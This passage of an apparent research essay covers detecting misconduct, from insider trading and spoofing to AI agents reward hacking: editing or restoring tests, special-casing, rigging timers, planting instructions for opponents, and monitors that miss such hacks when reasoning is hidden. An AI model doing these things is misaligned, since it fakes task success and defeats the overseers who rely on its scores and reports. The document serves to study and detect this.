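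That doesn't mean 35% of takeovers involved insider dealing. Between April 2024 and May 2025, newspapers reported on 42 of 110 deals before any official statement, according to City AM's *FCA ‘concerned’ over number of takeovers leaked to press*. Whoever talked to the journalist may have broken the rules, but a trader who buys after reading the article hasn't. Analysts also sometimes guess correctly which company will be bought next.

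The date of a takeover announcement can depend on the share price. White & Case's *FCA finds evidence of unusual trading ahead of 38% of takeover announcements* reports that press speculation or share price movements forced 40% of the announcements that opened a UK takeover in 2024. An event study works best when the timing of the news is unrelated to earlier prices. Because a rise in the share price can cause a takeover announcement, some abnormal price movements will come just before an announcement even if no insider has traded.

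To examine individual traders rather than prices, the FCA looks for accounts that don't normally trade a share, bought or sold much more than usual in the right direction before news came out, and made a large profit when it did. An honest trader who was lucky or well informed could still meet all three conditions.

### Bettors who can change the outcome

Prediction markets sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, on subjects from elections to the words a chief executive will use. While an insider profits from knowing about an event before other people do, a trader on a prediction market may be able to cause the event.

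In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet on him saying. He did it openly and there was no sign that he had bet, but he showed how easily one person could decide the result. In November 2025, the Institute for the Study of War said that somebody had made an unauthorised edit to its online map of the war in Ukraine. Bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, were relying on that map to settle a contract about a Ukrainian town. Such an edit can change who gets paid without changing the war, much as an agent can raise its score by rewriting its scorer without doing the task any better.

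One person could rig a temperature contract by heating the thermometer that determines the payout, even though the weather itself seems much harder to rig. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that trading in climate and weather contracts on Kalshi, another prediction market, was on pace to reach $1.1 billion a year. Kalshi now uses The Weather Company's data to settle some of them.

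French authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with weather sensors in Paris. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, equipment at Charles de Gaulle airport recorded a sharp rise in temperature and then a quick fall. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that Polymarket users had successfully bet on both spikes. The national weather service, Météo-France, filed a tampering complaint with the airport police.

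A comparison with another sensor in Paris showed that the spike was anomalous, and local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, NPR (2026) reported. This excludes a burst of warm air over the city, but a broken sensor could produce the same mismatch. Météo-France's technicians therefore examined the data and inspected the station before the complaint, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The agency told DL News that it had relied on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the data, but did not say what those findings were, so outsiders can't judge how firmly they exclude a fault.

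The betting also suggests tampering, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Somebody will hold the winning contract after almost any surprising temperature. Betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperature contracts that month, but people may have rushed to trade because the reading had jumped. The large sums that new accounts won on both days are stronger evidence, since the timing of a sensor fault should not depend on whether a new customer has bet on the reading. One trader deleted their account after the meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause, which could be a sign of guilt or of a wish to avoid attention.

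Together, this is good evidence of interference, but it doesn't identify who did it. Suggestions that someone used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer came from internet forums.

Other contracts could give bettors a reason to do far more damage. Some prediction markets take bets on wildfires, and experts warned that this could lead to disaster (Paddison, 2026, *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*). A bettor could win such a bet by starting a fire. A second, independent thermometer can expose a false reading, but readings from a deliberately set fire would be accurate, so investigators would have to find out how the fire began.

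### Orders that a trader plans to cancel

Spoofing changes what other traders see without changing the event they are betting on. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that no one has accepted yet. Many traders take a large volume of buy orders as a sign that the price is about to rise. A spoofer places large orders without intending to trade on them, waits for others to react, trades on the opposite side at the better price, and cancels the large orders.

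High-frequency traders, whose programs place and withdraw orders within fractions of a second, cancel about 98% of their orders, usually because prices have changed. Cancellations alone therefore can't reveal spoofing, which is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. A detector has to look for a sequence in which a trader places a small order on one side of the order book and much larger ones on the other, the small order trades, and the trader cancels the large ones almost at once. The detector can also compare how often an account's small and large orders trade, how long each kind stays open, and how many times the sequence repeats.

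Software can learn this pattern from examples, but exchange records don't label which orders were spoofs. *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques* (2024) therefore uses a simulated market, where every participant's actions are known. The researchers trained k-nearest neighbours, a method that classifies a new case by the labels of the most similar known cases, and then applied it to real order books from the Euronext exchange. They report robust detection, but the results were sensitive to details of the training data. This is a serious limitation because a real spoofer may not behave like the simulated ones.

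### The trader Michael Coscia

Even perfect detection of the sequence would not show whether the trader planned from the start to cancel the orders. American law makes it a crime to place orders with that plan, and in 2015 Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under that law, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). Prosecutors had to prove his intent even though a computer program had placed every order.

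*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit's appeal opinion, describes one of Coscia's trades in copper futures, which are contracts to buy or sell copper at a later date. His program offered to sell five contracts at 32755, above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, so that demand seemed to be rising, and the five contracts sold. Next, the program reversed the process. It placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and offers to sell 184 at falling prices, bought the five and cancelled the large orders. The whole sequence took about two-thirds of a second.

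Coscia's program did this tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011, placing more than 450,000 large orders. He made $1.4 million. The prosecution compared his orders with one another and with other traders' orders:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | about 52% of his small orders |
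| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Coscia accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent crude oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange over two months. John Redman, a compliance director there, testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size with one cancellation rate. He said Coscia was the only person he had looked at in that period whose large and small orders had completely different cancellation rates.

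These figures show that luck and ordinary trading are poor explanations, but they don't quite establish intent. Coscia argued that his orders were real, anyone could have accepted them, and thousands had led to trades. When regulators asked why the program protected only the large orders, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that protecting them reduced his risk, which is a sensible reason to watch a large order more closely than a small one.

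Jeremiah Park, who designed the two programs, gave the court much more direct evidence. He testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were "used to pump [the] market". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually measured in milliseconds), once the small orders were completely filled, or once a large order was partly filled. The last rule is hard to reconcile with Coscia's explanation. A trader who wants to buy 50 contracts may decide to cancel when the price moves, but has little reason to cancel because another trader has started selling to them. If Coscia only wanted to avoid risk, he could have avoided more of it by not placing the large orders.

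The jury convicted Coscia on all counts of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, he argued that the law was too vague to separate him from other traders who cancel nearly all their orders. The judges replied that the difference is what the trader intends when placing the order. A legitimate trader may attach conditions to an order but is willing to trade if they are met, whereas Coscia always meant to cancel.

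The court upheld the conviction in August 2017. It accepted that no single piece of circumstantial evidence necessarily proves spoofing, but held that the evidence as a whole was enough. The court asked only whether a rational jury could have reached that verdict, so the ruling doesn't show that the order statistics would have been enough without Park's testimony.

Prosecutors have since found other ways to show intent. In a later case against three former JPMorgan precious metals traders, colleagues testified that the defendants had taught them to spoof and became angry when someone accepted a spoof order before they could cancel it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*. The anger is useful evidence because a trader who wanted the order filled would have been pleased.

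### Strategies that nobody programmed

Coscia told a programmer what he wanted, but a trading agent can learn the same strategy without anyone asking for it. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd trained an agent by reinforcement learning in a simulated stock market, rewarding it only for profit, and it learned to spoof. When Byrd retrained it with a penalty for behaviour that a detector classified as spoofing, the agent avoided that behaviour even though it made less profit as a result.

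An investigator can use the same statistics on orders for an agent like Byrd's, and can collect better ones by having the agent trade in thousands of simulated markets. There is no equivalent of Park's testimony about the program's purpose, because the agent's only instruction was to make money. The training record shows which behaviour earned rewards, but a reward for profit also favours honest strategies.

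Nobody can read cancellation rules in a trained network as Park could read his own code, but an investigator can get weaker evidence of them by giving the agent the same order book twice and letting one of its large orders begin to fill in only one version. If the agent reliably cancels when the order starts to fill, and places no large orders when there are no other traders to influence, the large orders probably serve to move the price. That is evidence of what the strategy does, but it doesn't show that the agent represented the strategy as forbidden. An agent that has only seen prices and profits may never have learned that a rule exists. An investigator has more evidence to examine if the agent is a language model, which may have been trained on text about spoofing and may write down its plans.

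Similar results can also come from quite different learned strategies. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates several informed traders that learn by reinforcement. The traders made higher profits than competition should allow, as if they had agreed to hold back, though they couldn't communicate. In some markets they had learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In others, a shared flaw in how they learned made them all give up on aggressive trading too early. Profits alone can't distinguish these two causes, but an investigator could force one trader to be aggressive for a few rounds and see whether the others retaliate.

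Regulators don't always have to settle what the agent intended. Under the EU and UK rules, an order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted practice. A regulator could apply this test to the firm running a learned agent, relying largely on the order records. The American spoofing law requires that someone intended to cancel the order, which is hard to show if the developer asked the agent only to make a profit. Intent is easier to show if an exchange warns the firm about the pattern of cancelled orders and the firm leaves the agent running, but that would be evidence about what the firm knew rather than about the agent.

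## Tests in which honest success is impossible

An agent may leave no early submission or incriminating note. An evaluator who plans ahead can get stronger evidence by setting a task that no honest agent could pass. Luck and skill can explain many surprising results, but not a pass on a task that no permitted method can pass.

### What one pass is worth

Suppose cheating agents pass 90% of the time. On an ordinary task that honest agents pass 40% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, in favour of cheating, which is very weak evidence. If honest agents could never pass, the ratio would be infinite and a single pass would prove that the agent cheated.

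No evaluator can be certain that honest success is impossible. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the task was solvable or the scorer was faulty, and that honest agents pass 90% of the time in those cases. The chance of an honest pass is then 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. If cheating agents also pass 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.009, or 100. This is much stronger evidence than the monitor's flag, which had a ratio of 17, but the probability of cheating after a pass still depends on the base rate. A pass raises that probability to 96% if agents cheat in 20% of runs on such tasks, but only to about 50% if they cheat in 1%.

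Repeating a task doesn't raise the ratio, because an honest agent can pass a faulty task every time. Twenty passes on one task still give a ratio of 100, while a pass on each of two tasks gives 10,000 if faults in the two are independent. The evaluator can also raise the ratio by checking tasks beforehand. A check that finds nine in ten of the faulty tasks cuts their share from 1% to about 0.1%, which raises the ratio to about 1,000.

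### Unit tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains impossible versions of two existing sets of programming tasks: LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained algorithm problems, and SWE-bench Verified. Each task has a written specification and some unit tests, which are short checks that the code gives the right output. In the "one-off" version, one test passes only if the code gives a wrong answer, such as that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers to the same question.

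Agents had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

Some agents edited the tests. Others used special-casing: they wrote code that checks for the test's input and returns the answer needed to pass. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory checks both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how often the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time.

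Editing the tests is the only one of these methods that is tampering in the strict sense of changing the environment. The others are still reward hacking, but they change only the program the agent was supposed to write. A pass therefore shows that the agent used a method that wasn't permitted, and the investigator has to compare the files to find out which one.

The two versions also differ in how easily an honest agent could go wrong. Programmers often use tests to work out what an unclear specification means, so an agent might sincerely treat a one-off test as a clarification. That explanation doesn't fit code that counts its own calls in order to give two answers to the same question.

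A language model generated the altered tests, so some of them were faulty. Zhong and colleagues looked for faulty tests by running each altered SWE-bench test on the original correct solution and on unchanged code, both of which should fail. They removed the tasks in which at least one passed, which were 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. If they had kept the faulty one-off tasks, a pass would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 1 / 0.088, or 11. They did not check LiveCodeBench this way because it has no standard solutions.

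Some of the SWE-bench tasks may also still be faulty, because the check tried only one correct solution per task, and a different honest solution might still pass. A 1% chance of a fault may therefore be too low an estimate for tasks built from large pieces of real software.

### Exploits planted in advance

An evaluator can also plant an exploit in a task that honest agents can complete, and then watch for the agent using it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added a small file system to 21 text games. Their software flags four actions:

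- reading a hidden file that contains the solution
- exploiting a deliberate bug in the game's code
- reading the opponent's private instructions
- writing to a file that feeds messages to the opponent

Each run consisted of three games in a row. Across twelve models and the four exploits, an average of 17% of runs had a flag. Models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The software can detect with certainty that an agent opened the solution file, but it can't determine why. The instructions told the agent it had access to the file system and did not forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weaker model may trigger a bug without realising it.

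They give two reasons to think the behaviour is usually deliberate. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were about to cheat or exploit a bug. In ten-game runs of Wordle, a model that had used the exploit once almost always used it again. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but an agent that believed the file was a legitimate resource would also go back to it.

A flag is stronger evidence of deliberate cheating when the solution is harder to reach. At the easiest of six levels, the instructions told the agent where the solution was, and two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, opened it every time, but they never did so at any harder level. At the hardest level, the solution was encrypted and the key was in a different directory. An agent might open a clearly labelled file without thinking, but it is unlikely to find a key and decrypt a solution unless it wants the answer.

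Sending messages to the opponent is the exploit that most clearly counts as tampering, and was also the rarest. Seven of the twelve models never did it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 31% of runs. In a game about dividing two dollars, Gemini planned to insert an instruction telling its opponent to accept any offer, even $0.

### Hashes, file logs and a trusted score

Researchers were building tests for tampering detectors before agents often tampered on their own. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets in which every measurement could indicate success although the desired outcome had not occurred. In one, short programs try to steal a diamond from a virtual vault while three checks test for its shine, hardness and name. In a "fake positive", all three checks pass although the diamond is gone. The researchers created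 these cases themselves, so the datasets tested detectors but not whether agents would choose to tamper.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, put agents in a setting where they could choose. The agents had to improve machine-learning models, and the script that calculated the score was among the files they could edit. The detectors combined three sources of evidence:

1. A hash of the scoring script. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and any edit to the file changes it.
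2. A log of the files that the training program opened, which shows whether it read the test data.
3. A trusted score, calculated with a clean copy of the scoring script, to compare with the score the agent's copy reported.

Atinafu and Cohen counted a difference between the two scores as tampering only if the hash or the log also showed something wrong. In control runs, where the agent changed nothing, the scores still differed in 7 of 120 runs with one language model and 4 of 120 with the other. They labelled these runs inconclusive and reported no false positives. Relying on the score difference alone would have led to false accusations in about 5% of control runs.

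The control agent made no edits, so it could not have set off the hash check. The result doesn't show how often the detectors would flag an honest agent that edits the scoring script to fix a bug or print more detail.

This matters for the finding that agents attempted to tamper with the scoring script in half of the runs, although nobody had told them to. An "attempt" meant any edit that changed the script or how it reported the score. When agents could edit the script, reported scores tended to exceed the trusted ones, which an innocent change to the printed output wouldn't explain. A weak programmer could still inflate a score by accidentally breaking the script, and both language models, TinyLlama and an early Qwen, were far weaker than current ones.

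The figure of one half also may not apply to agents in general, because the runs were split equally between two agent designs. If one design edited the script every time and the other never did, the average would be exactly one half.

A file hash taken only at the end of a run can miss tampering. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran Claude models on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks and recorded every command in a log that the agents could not reach. In three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed the impossible test so it would pass, ran the tests and then restored the file. The final files were identical to the originals, so only the command log revealed the edit. File logs have gaps too, and the one in RewardHackingAgents can miss files that the agent opens through a separate program.

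### Four flags from one task

A detector's flags can be mostly evidence about one task rather than about the agent. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes an audit of 4,352 runs during the development of Occamy-1.0, a model for long office tasks. Automatic detectors scanned for signs of manipulation, reviewers then examined each run in the context of its task, and cases that still looked suspicious got a second review. The team confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. It confirmed four cases, all from repeated attempts at the same task.

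Four cases in 4,352 is about 1 in 1,100, but that rate describes hardly any of the tasks. Suppose the audit had covered 16 attempts at each of 272 tasks. If the four cases had fallen on runs at random, the chance of all four coming from one task would be

(15 / 4,351) × (14 / 4,350) × (13 / 4,349),

or about 1 in 30 million. Something about that task clearly mattered.

The Accio Team concluded that the hacking came mainly from defects in the tasks and the evaluation system rather than from strategic deception by the model. The clustering supports the claim about defects, but it is weaker evidence against deception, because a deceptive model could also exploit a defect.

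The team found other defects that produced false success. Some tasks asked the agent to interpret images through a service it could not access. The agent could still earn a reward by inventing a plausible description, without touching the scorer. Other tasks required a broken tool, and the agent could pass by reading the database behind it. An investigator who saw only that the agent had passed could not tell whether it had invented a description or read the database.

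Ghosh's results contain a similar cluster. A language model that judged the runs flagged 5 of 202 supposedly honest passes, and three of the five came from one control task. That task was meant to be solvable, but its test contradicted its description, which made honest success impossible. The agents had fitted their code to the test.

An investigator should group flags by task before blaming the agent. If several unrelated models are flagged on the same task, the task probably has a defect or an unusually obvious exploit. If one model is flagged on many tasks that other models complete honestly, the model is the more likely cause. Running a correct reference solution helps to separate the two cases, because it should pass the tests if the task is sound and fail them if the task is impossible.

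### Knowing about a conflict and knowing about a rule

Even on a properly checked task, a pass shows only which route the agent took, not what it knew about that route. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, looked for that knowledge in agents' reasoning. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted once all tests passed.

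Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs. The seven models cheated in 467 runs in total and edited the test file in only 27 of them. In 454 of the 467, two language models acting as judges agreed that the agent's reasoning showed it had recognised the conflict between the test and the specification. An unnoticed mistake is therefore a poor explanation for nearly all of these runs.

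However, the judges found that the agent had called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in only 161 of the runs. An agent can recognise a conflict without recognising that one way of resolving it is forbidden, and these instructions gave agents some reason to favour the tests. When Ozer and Nti added to the instructions that the specification took priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in 280 runs. Many of the agents had probably misinterpreted the original, unclear instructions. But the new wording also gave agents an honest way to finish, so the experiment doesn't show which change made the difference.

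A pass is better evidence of deliberate cheating if the instructions explicitly forbid the method used to get it. When told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85% of ImpossibleBench's conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. Under strict instructions to stop and not write code around the tests, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%. The 33% is stronger evidence of deliberate cheating by o3 than the higher figure, because the strict instructions left much less room for misunderstanding.

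An accusation of tampering should take into account what the instructions said. In a pilot by Ghosh that did not forbid editing tests, a small Qwen model edited the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and disclosed the edit every time, sometimes describing it as fixing a typo. A detector based only on actions would have counted all nine runs as false claims of success.

### Why the rates do not carry over

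Two studies gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks with one contradictory test, so it could pass only by cheating. It never cheated in Ozer and Nti's 120 runs, but it passed 39 of the 90 one-off tasks (43%) in Ghosh's study. Because the rates differ so much on such similar tests, neither is a good estimate of how often the model cheats elsewhere.

Small changes in wording, or in what an agent sees its teammates do, can have a similar effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to cheat on it. Adding a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

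The effect of difficulty differs between tests. In the text games, agents generally used the planted exploits more often as the games got harder. In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because it takes less work to understand the code well enough to get around its tests.

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave unusually well, or treat getting past the checks as the point of the exercise. Only 1 of 570 ordinary transcripts in Ghosh's study contained a remark that the task looked like a test. This is weak evidence that the models did not suspect one, because their private reasoning was unavailable and two of the three mostly wrote no visible text.

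Agents did respond to being told that they were being watched. On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet's cheating fell from 22 cases to 6 when the instructions included "This session is recorded," and to 1 when they said not to special-case the tests and did not mention observation. Ghosh also gave Sonnet a second command tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated four times but never used that tool to write the cheats, so fear of getting caught may not have been the main reason it cheated less.

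Agents can usually succeed honestly at ordinary work, but some real tasks are impossible by accident. In the July 2026 incident, for example, a misconfigured prompt led agents to think that no permitted solution existed. If 2% of an agent's tasks were like this and it cheated on 43% of them, Sonnet's rate on Ghosh's one-off tasks, it would cheat for this reason in about 0.9% of all its runs. Impossible tests don't measure how often the agent would cheat on the other 98%, where it could succeed honestly but might find cheating quicker.

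## Reading agent transcripts for signs of tampering

Finding out how often agents tamper in ordinary work requires reading transcripts of that work, usually more than people can read. For example, people reviewed only 2,690 of the 10,919 transcripts in MALT, a dataset METR published in October 2025 for testing monitors. Evaluators therefore use simple searches and language models to choose which transcripts people should read.

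### How an audit works

To find examples of reward hacking for its MALT dataset, METR selected runs with anomalous scores and searched transcripts for words such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "patch". It also had models classify some transcripts. People then reviewed every suspected case before METR added it to the dataset.

A search for high scores misses failed attempts to tamper, as it did with o3. A keyword search finds agents that write about what they are doing, but it also returns a lot of innocent text, because words like "patch" and "hack" are common in ordinary programming and in assigned hacking exercises. Neither search would find an agent that edits the scorer without comment and gets an ordinary score.

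A language model can look for conduct instead of particular words. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that sends each transcript to three reviewer models, together with:

- a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and a category for anything else
- information about the task, including the agent's score and the intended solution

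Each reviewer lists any cheating it finds, with its confidence from 1 to 10, its reasons and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the confidence scores and reports cases that average 5 or more.

In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI describes starting with "overzealous" reviewer models. It told them, for example, to flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. Most such flags are likely to be innocent, but a person can discard those, whereas nobody would consider a case that the reviewers missed. CAISI's staff read the flagged transcripts, rewrote the rubric to exclude the innocent ones and ran the reviewers again. They also kept their own verdicts to test each new version of the rubric. When the reviewer models disagreed, the cause was often an unclear rule.

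Some false alarms came from missing information. In hacking exercises, designers hide the flag in many ways, and the reviewers often mistook an intended route for a shortcut. The reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the official solution.

Other false alarms came from overly broad instructions to the agents. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional information about the vulnerability. It thought downloading the software's source code was reasonable, since human researchers often do so, but a reviewer that applied the rule as written would flag an agent for it. CAISI rewrote such rules to forbid only what it meant to forbid, and the number of false positives fell.

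A second model can also argue for the agent's innocence. In a study of 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, a second model reviewed every case that the first model had called severe. It wrote the strongest argument that nothing wrong had happened, then decided whether to overturn the flag.

All this improves the flags, but people mostly read flagged transcripts, so they learn little about what the monitor missed. CAISI had people validate every successful case of cheating it reported, and accepts that there may be others. An auditor can look for missed cases by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but this takes a lot of reading. The monitor in the earlier example left 9,420 runs unflagged. If an auditor read 300 of them and found no tampering, the rule of three would still allow for tampering in up to 1% of the unflagged runs, or about 94, which is more than the 85 the monitor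 caught.

Comparing two searches takes less work and gives an estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose a keyword search finds 40 cases, a monitor finds 60, and 30 cases appear in both. The monitor caught 30 of the 40 cases that the keyword search found, or 75%. If it also catches 75% of all cases, then there are 80 in total. The two searches found 70 between them, so they missed about 10.

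This calculation assumes that the searches miss cases independently. If both rely on what agents write, both will miss agents that tamper without writing about it, and the true number of missed cases will be higher than the estimate. METR still learned from such a comparison that its monitors had missed a few obvious reward hacks, which it had found by other methods.

### How accurate monitors are

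Evaluators can measure a monitor's accuracy only on transcripts whose explanation is already known. METR's MALT dataset has transcripts covering 403 tasks and 21 models. They include 103 examples of agents reward hacking without being told to, and 1,014 runs that people checked and judged benign. METR presumes another 8,229 runs are benign, but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong.

Six per cent of 8,229 is about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of natural reward hacks. If all of them were reward hacks, a monitor that flags 87% of hacks and 5% of clean runs would flag about 10% of the presumed benign runs. All those flags would count as false positives, although more than half would be correct. METR avoids this problem by testing monitors only on the runs that people reviewed.

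METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) on those runs, at a false-positive rate of 5%. METR chose 5% because its researchers could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. The 87% is based on only about 100 examples of reward hacking, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 92%.

Some monitors missed tampering that a programmer would spot at once. One agent, whose task was to make a program run faster, changed the computer's clock function so that the scorer would measure only a thousandth of the time that had really passed. A comment in the code described this as a "performance trick". OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without manipulating timers.

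Monitors had more trouble with TRACE, a set of 517 coding transcripts from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, January 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote realistic conversations in which an agent either cheats or works honestly, and three software engineers then checked them. The final set has 268 transcripts with reward hacking and 249 without. GPT-5.2, the best monitor, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

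Despite its name, that figure isn't the share of hacks the monitor caught, although the paper sometimes describes it that way. It is a macro F1 score. If p is the share of flags that are correct and d is the detection rate, then

F1 = 2pd / (p + d).

The macro version averages this score for spotting hacks with the equivalent score for recognising honest runs. On TRACE, a monitor that never flagged anything would score 0 for hacks and about 65% for honest runs, which averages to roughly a third. So the 45% is a poor result, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 missed 55% of the hacks.

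The single score also doesn't distinguish false accusations from missed hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations but missed most of the hacks. It would be a bad choice for finding cases for people to review, and a better one where a false accusation does a lot of harm.

Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the monitors' mistakes and found that monitors often cleared an agent because the user in the transcript had accepted the work without noticing the hack. The monitors were also too lenient when the agent openly described what it had done. Disclosure matters when judging whether an agent was trying to deceive someone, but it doesn't make a hack a valid solution.

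Three of the monitors each made many mistakes but agreed with one another on 91% of transcripts, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. Averaging their scores, as CAISI does with its reviewers, wouldn't correct those mistakes.

### What monitors can see without the reasoning

Monitors often read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so an agent that writes little may be harder to catch. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, measured how much this matters. They instructed three models to look for ways to pass a task's tests without solving the task, and collected 3,632 successful hacks on 331 tasks. GPT-5.4 then gave each hack a suspicion score in three versions of its transcript, for comparison with 2,352 honest runs:

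| Version of the hack's transcript | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 | 82% |
| Rewritten to remove explicit mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Commands and outputs only | 0.92 | 44% |

AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest run. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Here, AUC fell only slightly while the detection rate almost halved. So a monitor with a high AUC can still miss most hacks at a false-positive rate its users could tolerate.

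In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) cite the fall from 82% to 44% as a sign that the monitor depends too much on what agents write. Their own detector, a small model trained on the same dataset, depended on it even more. It caught 83% of hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 9% when it couldn't. A version trained without reasoning caught 23%. This version tended to catch agents that searched for the task's checking scripts and to miss those that only listed and read files, as honest agents also do.

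The fall from 82% to 44% exaggerates the effect, because the agents had been told to hack and often mentioned those instructions. An agent that tampers on its own would have no such instructions to mention. The fall from 62% to 44% is a fairer measure of what reasoning adds. Belenky and colleagues found that 34% of the rewritten transcripts still referred to the agent's assignment, but the monitor did no worse without them, catching 71% of the hacks in a smaller test set that excluded them.

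The comparison is also uneven, because Bercovich and colleagues removed the commentary from the hacks but left it in the honest runs. In practice, an evaluator who can't see an agent's reasoning can't see it in honest runs either. Without an explanation of what the agent was doing, honest runs might look more suspicious, which would lower the detection rate further, or less suspicious, which would raise it.

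METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking in MALT, though it clearly made sandbagging harder to detect. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the code, while a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. METR had few reward hacks with visible reasoning to test, and it hid only the private reasoning, whereas Bercovich and colleagues removed everything the agent wrote except its commands. Both results may be right, since an agent's ordinary messages can describe a hack even when its reasoning is hidden.

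### Why results on labelled transcripts may not hold in use

A labelled set contains only the tampering that somebody found or produced. If evaluators found their examples by searching for words such as "exploit", the set will have too many agents that write about what they are doing. Suppose 60% of tampering agents write about their tampering, and a monitor catches 95% of those and 50% of the silent ones. Its true detection rate is 77%, but if agents that write about their tampering make up 90% of the labelled set, the measured rate will be about 90%.

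Telling agents to misbehave produces more examples, but they may not resemble tampering that agents do uninstructed. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, and the model often mentioned the instruction in its reasoning. METR then had another model edit the reasoning so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". A monitor that catches one of these edited runs has caught an agent that states its intention outright, which a more careful agent wouldn't do.

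A monitor's accuracy can depend heavily on where the transcripts come from. *RH-Detect* compares six inexpensive models as monitors on 5,021 cases from six datasets. The best AUC was 0.962. But the four strongest monitors with results for all six datasets were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, which contain long transcripts of agents using tools, than on the other four datasets, and their detection rates were 25 to 28 points lower. Since agents do most of their work in long runs with tools, MALT and TRACE are probably the better guide to how monitors will perform in practice. The datasets also differ in their labels and in how researchers produced the hacks, so length and tool use may not be the only causes of the gap.

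GPT-5 Nano was the least accurate monitor overall but narrowly the most accurate on MALT and TRACE, so an evaluator who chose by overall score would have rejected the best monitor for those two datasets. Across all the datasets, it flagged 35% of clean runs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2% at the same threshold of 50 out of 100. The same suspicion score therefore means different things from different monitors, and an evaluator has to set the threshold separately for each one.

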